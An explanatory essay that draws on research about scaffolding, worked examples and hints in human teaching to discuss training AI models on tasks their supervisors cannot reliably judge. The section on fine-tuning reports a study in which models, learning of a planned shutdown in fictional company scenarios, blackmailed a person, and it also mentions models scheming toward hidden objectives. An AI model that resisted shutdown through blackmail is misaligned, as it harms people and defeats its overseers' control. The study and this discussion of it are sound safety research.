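# Scaffolded instruction research as a guide to training AI models beyond their supervisors' ability

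## Scaffolding in teaching, and the problem of supervising what one cannot judge

In research on teaching, scaffolding is help that lets a learner do a task they cannot yet do alone. The teacher removes it as the learner improves. The term comes from the temporary frames that builders use to reach the upper part of a wall. The psychologists Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) first treated the idea at length in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, and researchers have since applied it to parents' games with infants, classroom lessons and teaching software.

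AI developers have also adopted the term "scaffolding". *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a system in which one language model teaches another. The teacher reads records of the student's training run and adds strategies and hints to the student's practice prompts.

A teacher who helps a child with a puzzle knows what the finished puzzle looks like. Developers now also train AI models on work that their human supervisors cannot reliably mark, such as judging whether a body of research supports its conclusion. Decades of experiments on teaching may still be useful for this training, but the teacher knew the answer in the classic experiments, and some of the findings may depend on that.

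### The tutor and the pyramid

In the 1976 study, an adult tutor worked with thirty children aged three to five. Each child's goal was to build a pyramid from 21 blocks, whose pegs, holes and depressions limited how they could fit together. *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004) describes how the child played freely for five minutes before the tutor showed how a pair of blocks joined and pointed out some features of the pieces. After that, the tutor helped as little as possible, stepping in only when the child got into difficulty or stopped working.

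Wood and colleagues divided the tutor's work into six functions. Recruitment means getting the child interested in the task as the tutor defines it, and frustration control means keeping failure bearable. Direction maintenance means keeping the child working towards the pyramid. Reduction in degrees of freedom means cutting the number of things the child has to handle at once. In *The Why?* (2021), the text of a 2002 talk, Wood recalls that mothers helping with the same kind of puzzle often rested a hand over a block to stop it from monopolising the child's attention. Demonstration means showing an idealised version of the act. Marking critical features, in the psychologist Barbara Rogoff's summary, which *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces, means pointing out discrepancies between what the child has made and the ideal solution. This is the most demanding function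 for the tutor, who must have the ideal solution in mind to perform it.

Training a model involves little like recruitment or frustration control, because the developers decide how long the run continues. The other four functions consist at least partly of information about the task, which a developer can write into a prompt.

The help works only if the child can recognise a solution before being able to produce one. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) quotes the 1976 paper's statement of this condition, "comprehension of the solution must precede production". A three-year-old who cannot see that a finished layer is right and a lopsided one wrong will get little from a demonstration, and will not know when to stop. Wood later advised choosing tasks that the learner can just begin to recognise but not yet produce. This condition applies to the learner. The tutor's ability to recognise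 a good pyramid was assumed, but the equivalent ability becomes doubtful when people supervise a model on work beyond them.

Sherin and colleagues borrow the psychologist Patricia Greenfield's distinction between scaffolding and what B. F. Skinner called shaping. In shaping, the trainer sets a series of simpler tasks that approach the target, whereas scaffolding keeps the task the same and reduces the learner's share of it. They also observe that any claim about scaffolding is a comparison between two situations, one with the support and one without. A calculator makes a pupil better at word problems, but if pupils will have calculators all their lives, it is unclear what calling one a scaffold adds.

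### Contingency, fading and the zone of proximal development

Researchers later used the word "scaffolding" so freely that Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, complained that its significance had become unclear. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of the preceding decade's literature, identified three key characteristics. Contingency means adjusting help to the learner's current performance, with more after a failure and less after a success. Fading is the gradual withdrawal of help. Transfer of responsibility happens when the learner takes control of the task from the teacher.

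A tutor who gives less help after each success is already fading it, so the characteristics tend to occur together, but one can be present without another. A teacher might withdraw help on a fixed timetable without looking at the learner, or withdraw all of it from a pupil who then sits waiting for the next instruction. The experimental case for contingency goes back to a 1978 study of 32 children. Hendrick writes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that nobody directly replicated the study for 45 years.

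Educators often link scaffolding with the zone of proximal development, an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between the level at which a child solves problems alone and the higher level the child reaches "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more able peers". Pea explains that two children who do equally well alone can have different zones. Vygotsky considered the assisted level more relevant to instruction.

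Stone found no explicit reference to Vygotsky in the 1976 paper, although Bruner had written the introduction to the first English translation of Vygotsky's *Thought and Language*. Stone credits the educational researcher Courtney Cazden with connecting scaffolding to Vygotsky's work in 1979. Stone also wrote that neither Vygotsky nor his colleague Alexander Luria had used the term, but *The early history of the scaffolding metaphor* has since corrected this with examples from Luria and from Vygotsky's notebooks.

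As a measurement, the zone of proximal development is the difference between a child's score with help and their score without it. For both scores, someone has to decide whether the child has solved the problem.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which training adjusts.

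In imitation, the supervisor supplies a prompt $x$ together with a good response $y$, and the training procedure changes the weights so as to make that response more probable. Formally, it lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss reaches zero if the model gives every token of the example a probability of 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the example is correct. If the supervisor's responses contain mistakes, the mistakes become more probable along with the rest.

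In reinforcement learning, the supervisor supplies scores instead of examples. The model attempts the same task several times, a marker scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. A common version compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Hints can help when a model never solves a problem alone, since it may sometimes solve it with part of the solution in its prompt. However, *AutoScaffold* shows how overly strong help can also eliminate the learning signal.

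Scores can come from a verifier, such as a unit test or a proof checker, which does not rely on anyone's opinion. No verifier exists for advice, essays and much research, so developers use people's ratings, often through a reward model, a separate model trained to predict those ratings. A supervisor who works with scores need not be able to do the task. But training on scores makes any high-scoring answer more likely, including a wrong answer that the marker mistakes for a right one.

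AI engineers also use "scaffold" to mean the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, storing its notes and calling it again after each step. That software is normally permanent, so by the teaching definition it is closer to the calculator than to the tutor. *AutoScaffold* uses the word in the teaching sense. Its scaffolds go into the training prompts, and the teacher model revises them and adjusts how often some of them appear as the student learns.

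### Tasks that people cannot reliably mark

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

Both parts of the definition are necessary because a fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, which a fuzzy task lacks. For example, it is difficult to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues also class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, and they attribute models' skill at it to training on tasks of that kind, where human feedback is dependable.

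Systematic reviewer errors are a bigger problem for training than random ones, which a developer could average out by collecting more reviews. Reviewers who share a blind spot approve the same bad answer every time, and training then makes that answer more probable. So the errors that remain in a model's work will tend to be those its human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on a historical example to argue that much research belongs in this category. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiments and Einstein's special relativity forced them to abandon it. The example shows that experts can be wrong together for a long time, but also that experiments can correct them, which Bowkis and colleagues grant happens in most fields. They expect less of this correction in research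 on whether advanced AI is safe, because there the experiment that exposes a mistaken assessment could be the release of a dangerous system.

A task can be extremely difficult without being hard to supervise. A model might find a proof that no mathematician would have found, and a proof checker could still check whether it was correct. How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who supervises it. The paper proposes, among other things, research on tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot. Researchers can then use the expert's verdict as a stand-in for the truth and measure how much a given method helps the layperson.

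### Doing, judging and diagnosing

A supervisor who "cannot supervise" may be unable to do the task, to judge the result, or to diagnose the learner, which means working out what the learner can already do and where and why it goes wrong. A primary-school teacher can normally do all three. A high-jump coach may be too old to jump but can still see whether the bar stayed up and what was wrong with the run-up.

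Even six-year-olds can know how to do a task without being able to diagnose what a partner needs. Wood describes a study in which pairs of children had to agree whether they had enough money to buy something. To get the answer, they had to treat a 10-pence coin as ten and count on from there. One boy counted the coin as one and ran short. His partner picked it up, told him it was ten, counted on slowly through the pennies, and left him room to try. The next day, the boy who had been helped managed a variety of such tasks alone. This was only one pair, and the researchers had chosen children on the verge of the discovery. Other children in the study knew perfectly well how to count on but seemed unable to fit their help to what their partner was doing.

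Judging and diagnosing are harder to separate, because finding out where a learner went wrong generally requires knowing that it did. A supervisor who cannot judge the result can make only superficial diagnoses, such as noticing that a model contradicts itself between two attempts. The teacher model in *AutoScaffold* can do a good deal of diagnosis by querying training statistics, single attempts and groups of attempts at one task. But it can identify the tasks that the student persistently fails only because each attempt has already been graded.

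### What a teaching method needs from the supervisor

Whether a teaching method can work on a model depends first on what the supervisor must provide. This may be a reference solution, a check of the result, a diagnosis of the learner, or a test the learner takes without help.

Demonstration and marking critical features both require a reference solution, meaning a correct answer that the supervisor already has. A check establishes only whether an attempt has succeeded. Wood designed the pyramid puzzle himself, and he and Heather Wood worked through it with more than 600 children. Some still solved it in ways he had never envisaged, such as building from the corners outwards. A tutor who compared each move with a model answer would have corrected those children throughout, while one who checked the finished pyramid would have passed them.

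Contingency requires the tutor to make a diagnosis and check each step, because the tutor has to know whether the last piece of help worked. Fading requires a test in which the learner tries the task alone and the tutor checks whether the performance holds up. A supervisor who cannot judge results can still withdraw help, but will not find out how this affected the learner's performance.

A teaching method can carry over to AI training only if the inputs it needs are still available or something else can replace them. Proponents of scalable oversight (methods that help a supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided) hope to provide such replacements. Even with the right inputs, the method may not work, since a model may respond to help quite differently from a child.

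For example, a company's researchers might write a sixty-page argument, based on ten studies, that a new AI system is safe to release. The developers might then want to train a model to judge whether the conclusion follows. A tutor would show the model some good reviews, hint at where to look, and withdraw the hints as the model improved.

The first difficulty is getting good reviews, because nobody has a reference solution. Experts disagree about arguments like this, and even a review they all admire may contain an error they all share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a system is not scheming, meaning not pursuing a hidden objective. A reader who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken framework for understanding how such systems behave, the evidence in all ten fails. A reviewer who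 missed this shared assumption would write a demonstration that trained the model to miss it too.

A supervisor can check parts of the job. A program can rerun the statistics, and a person can look up whether a cited paper contains the figure in question, but neither can settle whether an experiment on a small model bears on a large one. The supervisor can also plant an error in the argument to see whether the model finds it, though this only shows how the model handles the kinds of errors people think to plant. Deleting the hints to test the model without help is easy, but if the resulting review is worse in a way the supervisor cannot see, the model will appear to no longer need the hints.

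Developers can recover the missing inputs by changing the task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists settled too recently for the answers to be in the model's training data. With these problems, the supervisor has a reference solution, can check the verdict, can see where the model goes wrong and can test the model on its own. But the model practises reviewing only arguments that people eventually settled. To find out whether the skill extends to arguments that nobody can yet settle, the supervisor would need a way to check the model's verdicts on them, which is what was missing from the original task.

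## Worked examples and demonstrations

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution, which the learner studies instead of solving. To teach pupils how to find $a$ in an equation such as $(a+b)/c = d$, a teacher might write out

$$\frac{a+b}{c} = d \quad\Rightarrow\quad a+b = cd \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = cd - b$$

and then set a similar equation as an exercise. Many educators used to think that pupils learned to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them. Experiments since the 1980s have found that beginners often do better if they spend some of that time reading solutions.

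### The algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested the idea stated in the title of their paper, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*. Earlier research on chess players had suggested that experts rely on schemas, stored patterns that let them recognise a type of problem and know what to do with it. Other studies had suggested that people acquire schemas slowly when they have to search for a solution.

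In five experiments, some students studied worked examples while others solved conventional problems. Studying the examples took considerably less time. On a later test with similar problems, the students who had studied examples took about half as long as the others and made about a fifth as many errors, according to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the study.

However, the benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples, and even modest changes removed it. A pupil who had studied the equation above might do no better than anyone else on $c/(a+b) = d$. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners' knowledge of the general rules of algebra is confined to a small number of schemas, and that beginners may need a lot of practice on more varied problems to abstract the rules themselves.

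The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which researchers developed after these experiments. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains the theory in terms of two kinds of memory. Long-term memory stores schemas and has no practical limit. Working memory holds whatever a person is attending to and can hold very little when the material is new.

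A student with the right schema sees an equation as one familiar thing. A student without it has to try a move, check whether it helped, and try another, while keeping the original equation, the goal and the failed moves in mind. This search can take up so much working memory that little is left for noticing the pattern that would make the next problem easier, so the student may get the answer but learn almost nothing. A worked example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on how each line leads to the next.

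Cognitive load theory calls the effort needed to understand the material intrinsic load, and the effort wasted because of how a teacher presents it extraneous load. The evidence that worked examples help by reducing extraneous load is less direct than the evidence that they help at all. In several of the experiments Kalyuga reviews, researchers estimated load from learners' own ratings of how difficult the material was.

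### How large the effect is

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. The learners ranged from primary-school pupils to students in higher education. The average effect was $g = 0.48$.

An effect size expresses a difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary:

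$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{examples}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. The statistic $g$ is $d$ with a small correction for studies with few participants. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 marks, an effect of 0.48 means the examples group scored nearly 5 marks higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the average pupil in that group would beat about 68% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the effect were zero. The groups still overlap heavily, and a random pupil from the examples group would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group about 63% of the time.

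An effect size is meaningful only if we know what the researchers compared. It also depends on who took part, since the same 5-mark gain produces a larger $d$ in a class whose pupils are at a similar level.

Many teachers and researchers have tried to improve worked examples with self-explanation prompts, which ask the learner why each step is justified. For the equation above, the prompt might be "Why does the second line contain $cd$?" They hope the learner will connect the step with a general rule and so be able to use it elsewhere. Yet Barbieri and colleagues found a smaller effect when examples included such prompts than when they didn't. They concluded that adding prompts "may not be a fruitful design modification".

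This does not mean that prompts made worked examples worse than solving problems. The comparison is also between studies, and those that used prompts may have differed in other ways. But cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect prompts to fail sometimes. Explaining a step takes effort, and a beginner who can barely follow the solution may not be able to do both.

An erroneous example shows a solution that contains a mistake. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects for correct examples alone than for incorrect ones or a mixture of both. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average benefit was only $g = 0.136$, enough to move the average learner from the 50th percentile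 of the comparison group to about the 55th. Erroneous examples worked better when learners received an explanation of the error or prompts to explain it themselves.

So explanation seems to help with wrong solutions, although Barbieri and colleagues found that prompts for it did not help with worked examples in general. This may be because a pupil can copy the method of a correct solution without being able to justify it, whereas copying a wrong solution is useless, and a pupil who never finds out what is wrong with it may learn the mistake. Teaching with wrong solutions is therefore more demanding, since the teacher has to know where the error is and why it is one.

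### When help starts to hinder

Beginners and advanced learners respond to the same help in opposite ways, a finding known as expertise reversal. *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) pooled 60 studies of it, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning & the Brain, learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support ($d = 0.505$), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse ($d = -0.428$). The average advanced learner with high support would outscore only about a third of advanced learners with low support.

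High support in these studies included more than worked examples. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools.

Kalyuga describes experiments that followed the same trainees as they improved. In one, seventeen people learned to write equations for electrical relay circuits, either from worked examples or by exploring circuits on a screen. At first the examples worked better, with an effect of 0.69, but after a series of training sessions exploring worked better, with an effect of −0.33. In another experiment, on writing programs for relay circuits, the advantage of worked examples over problem-solving only shrank, from 0.90 to 0.23. The groups were small, and the "experts" had some weeks of training on a narrow kind of task.

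A detailed solution can harm a trainee who already has a method. Kalyuga's explanation is that people cannot easily avoid processing what is in front of them, so the trainee matches each line of the solution against their own method, which uses working memory for no gain. The printed method may also conflict with the trainee's own, and reconciling the two takes further effort. The teachers' summary adds a motivational explanation, that heavy support reduces an advanced learner's sense of autonomy.

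A learner can be an expert on the easy version of a task and a beginner on the hard one. Kalyuga reports a study in which school pupils used a simulation of a gas, with or without pictures such as burners to represent temperature. When only two quantities changed at once, the pictures helped pupils with little science knowledge and hindered the rest. When temperature, pressure and volume all changed together, the pictures helped everyone. To withdraw worked examples at the right time, a teacher therefore has to know how well the learner can do the particular task. The teacher can then fade the examples by leaving out more and more steps.

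### Two ways to give a model an example

A developer can put solved problems in a model's prompt before the new problem, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect doesn't carry over to other prompts. A developer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on demonstrations of good responses, using the imitation loss. The model should then respond in a similar way without examples in the prompt.

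Fine-tuning on worked examples is closer to what the psychologists studied than putting the examples in a prompt. Their students studied the examples, then took a test without them. A prompted model still has the examples during the test, so its score shows only how much they help while they are available.

Cognitive load theory, as it stands, does not explain why worked examples help a model, either in a prompt or during training. In people, searching for a solution and learning from it compete for the same limited working memory. A model answering a prompt is not updating its weights, so searching for a solution cannot interfere with lasting learning. When the model is trained, the procedure calculates weight updates from the finished text in the same way whether the solution came at once or after pages of false starts. Fruitless search does stall reinforcement learning, but only because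 there is no success to reinforce, and giving the model a partly completed solution can help it reach one.

A model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, which can be very large. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 worked solutions in one prompt. Long prompts can still hurt performance, however, and worked examples add to a model's load, whereas they reduce a person's. In an experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), one set of retrieved examples was much longer than another and led to lower accuracy. Using fewer examples from the longer set, so that the total lengths matched, brought accuracy back to about 68%.

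### What examples in the prompt do instead

Some of the apparent benefit of giving models worked examples comes from how the models format their answers. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models on two sets of mathematics problems, with and without examples showing the intermediate steps. The examples at first appeared to help. But the standard marking program took the last number in a response as the answer, and models working without examples often put their answer in a box elsewhere in the response. Once the researchers corrected the marking on one of the sets, the models scored higher without examples.

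Cheng and colleagues then replaced half of the words in the examples with "XXX". This made little difference in most settings, and the largest model they tested sometimes scored slightly higher. A human pupil would presumably find such examples harder to learn from. Some weaker and older models benefited from intact examples, even with corrected marking, which suggests that the steps gave them something they could not produce alone.

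Examples can also lead a model to use information it has already worked out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) invented small worlds in which each position on a grid had the name of a fruit. The model saw a list of fruits from a random walk between neighbouring positions, and had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Earlier work had found that models fail at this. Solved examples from other grids raised the accuracy of nine models from seven families. The fruits were in different places on those grids, so the models could not succeed by copying an answer.

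The researchers could also recover the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity, equally well with or without examples in the prompt. But erasing this layout hurt the model's predictions more when the prompt contained examples. The examples apparently made the model more likely to use its map of the grid in answering, but did little to help it form that map.

### Whether strong reasoning models still benefit

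Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on school mathematics problems. Mathstral, a model trained specially for mathematics, solved 83.8% of them without examples. With one to sixteen human-written examples, it solved at most 74.2%.

By contrast, examples helped Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model. It solved 67.3% of the problems when given only the question and up to 80.3% with human-written examples. However, it reached 81.4% without examples when the researchers began its response with "Let's think step by step". The examples seem to have helped this model mostly by prompting it to write out its working.

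Pushkin and colleagues blame a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Mathstral already writes out its reasoning, so an example gives it little guidance but still pulls its response towards someone else's style and format. Their best evidence is that when they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples, its accuracy was between 81.6% and 83.6%, close to its score with no examples.

Better examples do not necessarily solve the problem. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, as examples, choosing the most relevant ones for each test question. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a single example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. All five models tested did worse, even some that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and so had seen the style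 before.

Wang and colleagues found that models copied steps from examples that only looked similar to the new problem, or missed the useful part of the method. In one case, the example used a rule about adjacent pairs, while the test question was about people choosing chairs in a row, where two could sit together but not three. The model answered as if no two people could sit next to each other. Accuracy improved when the model first wrote down how the two problems differed and which ideas carried over, then solved the new one without the example in view. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 48% on the competition problems, up from 34% with no examples.

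Chung and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, reasoning models improved as the number of worked solutions grew, while other models became unstable or got worse. One reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, scored 66% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73% with 128, and used about a quarter less reasoning text with 128. That comparison does not show whether 16 examples were better than none.

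The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues supplied one to three examples that closely matched the question. Chung and colleagues found that, on reasoning problems, the most similar examples produced worse results than dissimilar or unselected ones. Two questions can share most of their words but need different methods. A few close matches encourage a model to copy them, whereas a large and varied set may give it a better chance of learning the procedure.

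Adding examples had a negligible effect on a task closer to research judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would turn out better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy by +0.24, −0.58 and −0.69 percentage points at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Much smaller models, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pairs, did better than GPT-5, whether or not GPT-5 was given the examples. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

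### The same outcome from a different cause

Mathstral's losses resemble expertise reversal, in that a specialist did worse with help that benefited a generalist. If the cause were also the same, redundant examples should do the most harm. Mathstral's own solutions were the most redundant examples it could be given, yet they barely hurt its performance. The harm came from human solutions, which were correct but unlike its own. Kalyuga's point about conflicting methods fits better, although in people the conflict does harm by using up working memory, while Wang and colleagues describe models that adopt the example's method too readily.

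Worked examples also often harm weaker models more than stronger ones, which undermines the comparison with human learners. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning models gained from extra worked solutions and the others did not, roughly the reverse of what happens with people. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that rewording the inputs of examples could substantially lower accuracy even when the examples stayed correct, particularly in smaller models and on harder tasks.

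Models therefore resemble pupils only in outcome, and only in some experiments. A developer can't use research on pupils to determine whether a model no longer needs its examples. They have to score the model with and without the examples, and Cheng and colleagues found that even a small fault in the scoring can reverse the result.

### Training on examples with reasons

Examples can help a model when they appear in its prompt even if training on them does not. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) covers predicting dementia from medical histories. Written explanations that had failed as training material still helped when the researchers put five of them in the prompt. The average score rose from 0.563 to 0.648, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Experiments on prompts are therefore a poor guide to the effect of fine-tuning on the same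 text.

Some of the most informative evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers wanted to stop a model misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In a typical one, the model works as an agent in a company, learns that someone plans to shut it down, and has the means to blackmail that person. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests.

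The researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved properly. Misbehaviour fell to 15%. They then produced new sets of responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI still acted properly in these responses, but was more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for its action. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results, so the amount of data did not explain the difference.

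In another set, the user rather than the AI faced such a dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of this set did as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with reasons. It also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response in this set to fit the company's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

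Self-explanation is one possible interpretation of these results, but Kutasov and colleagues do not test it. A pupil who explains a step has to construct the explanation, whereas here the explanation is already in the training text and the imitation loss makes it more probable word by word. In that respect, the training is closer to studying a worked example with the teacher's commentary. But Claude wrote the explanations itself, so the comparison with self-explanation has some basis. The results do not contradict the disappointing findings on self-explanation prompts in mathematics lessons, which concern how people respond to being asked for reasons.

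The experiment's result also has simpler possible explanations. The extra instructions did more than ask for reasons. The most effective version told the model to oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the resulting transcripts may have worked because they expressed those values more strongly. A model trained to discuss its obligations before acting may also do so in the test, and that text may then steer what it does next. Finally, the model may have learned little from the plain transcripts because it already behaved properly in most cases and they showed it doing so in much its usual way.

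Another weakness of training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was that it improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The algebra students had a similar difficulty when the problems changed. The same correct actions can fit many different rules, so the actions alone do not determine which rule the learner will infer. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by giving identical fine-tuning to two models that had first been trained on documents describing different intended values. The models could learn different values from the same demonstrations.

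### Examples that nobody can vouch for

Sweller and Cooper could solve the algebra problems they set, so they could write the worked examples themselves. When a task is beyond the supervisor's ability, the obvious alternative is to have a model write the example.

The supervisor still has to decide which solutions to keep. Pushkin and colleagues had their models solve 7,500 problems and kept the solutions whose final answers were correct. They could do this because the dataset included the answers, but they still found some solutions that reached the correct answer without justifying it. A filter that checks only the answer will pass these solutions, and a model trained on them would learn to skip the justification too.

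On tasks without an answer key, the filter has to be someone's judgement or a reward model. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, a type of reward model. This worked even less well than checking only whether the AI had behaved properly. They think the preference model had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in that setting. The simpler check was possible because anyone reading a transcript can see whether it contains blackmail. Readers can't see as easily whether a review of a sixty-page safety argument is sound.

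Adding reasons to a demonstration does not remove this difficulty and could make it worse. If a demonstration gave only the verdict of the reviewer who overlooks the assumption shared by all ten papers on scheming, the model might learn little beyond that case. If it also explained, clearly and persuasively, why ten studies are better than one, the model would learn a justification it could apply to other arguments too.

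## Hints that bring a task within reach

A hint gives a learner a clue or part of a solution and leaves them to do the rest. Developers give hints to models mainly because reinforcement learning stalls on tasks that a model never solves.

### Why training stalls

Most of the methods below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so it needs both successes and failures in the group.

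Suppose a model makes $G$ attempts at a task and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, so the probability of a useful group, with some successes and some failures, is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

*AutoScaffold* sets out this formula and credits it to an earlier paper on hints. The values for groups of 8 and 64 attempts are:

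| Chance that one attempt succeeds, $p$ | $u(p)$ for $G = 8$ | $u(p)$ for $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The formula counts useful groups but doesn't measure how much the model learns from each one. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a single success among eight attempts counts as +2.65 and each failure as −0.38. A rare success can therefore have a large effect. Some versions leave out the division, and the strength of the signal then depends on $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single score. Like $u(p)$, this peaks at $p = 0.5$, but it falls off sooner. At $p = 0.25$ it is 75% of its maximum, whereas $u(p)$ for eight attempts is 91% of its maximum.

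Making more attempts helps, but if each succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, a developer would need almost 700 for an even chance of one success. Problems out of a model's reach are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a popular mathematics training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

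A developer might instead add easier problems and hope that the skill carries over. Qu and colleagues tried this with 256 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. Training on those problems alone raised the share that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts from 7.4% to 32.9%, so the model must have had a small chance of solving some of them from the start. When the researchers mixed in 256 easier problems, the share reached only 23.8%. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks where the model already earns reward, at the expense of the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, the model took much longer to learn the hard problem when the easy one was unrelated than when the two were closely related.

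### How strong a hint should be

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 25% of the time with a hint. In a group of eight attempts, the hint raises the chance of a useful mix of successes and failures from 0.08 to 0.90. A stronger hint that raises the success rate to 99% brings that chance back down to 0.08, because the model usually succeeds on all eight attempts.

A hint can easily reveal too much. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a model's success rate on 100 problems as they revealed more of each solution. For most problems, the rate stayed near zero up to a certain point and then rose rapidly to almost 100%. That point differed between problems, so revealing the same fraction of every solution will be useless for some problems and give others away.

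### Clues in words

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the vaguest hint and gives more specific ones only if the model keeps failing. It gives no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from things like an unfamiliar answer format and disappear with practice. After that, whenever every attempt at a problem fails, the program adds a hint that names the required concept or formula. If the model still fails, the program adds an outline of a plan, and then a concrete step of the calculation. It reveals each hint in pieces and stops at the first correct solution, which replaces one of the failed attempts.

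With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% for ordinary GRPO. The most striking gain was from 30.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so the model solved four more. The rise from 75.8% to 80.0% on a test of 500 problems is better evidence that the method helps.

The order and timing of the hints mattered too. When the model received only the concrete calculation steps, its average fell to 48.4%. When hints were available from the start of training, it fell to about 46%, almost as low as with no hints. Zhang and colleagues think the early hints made the model dependent on them.

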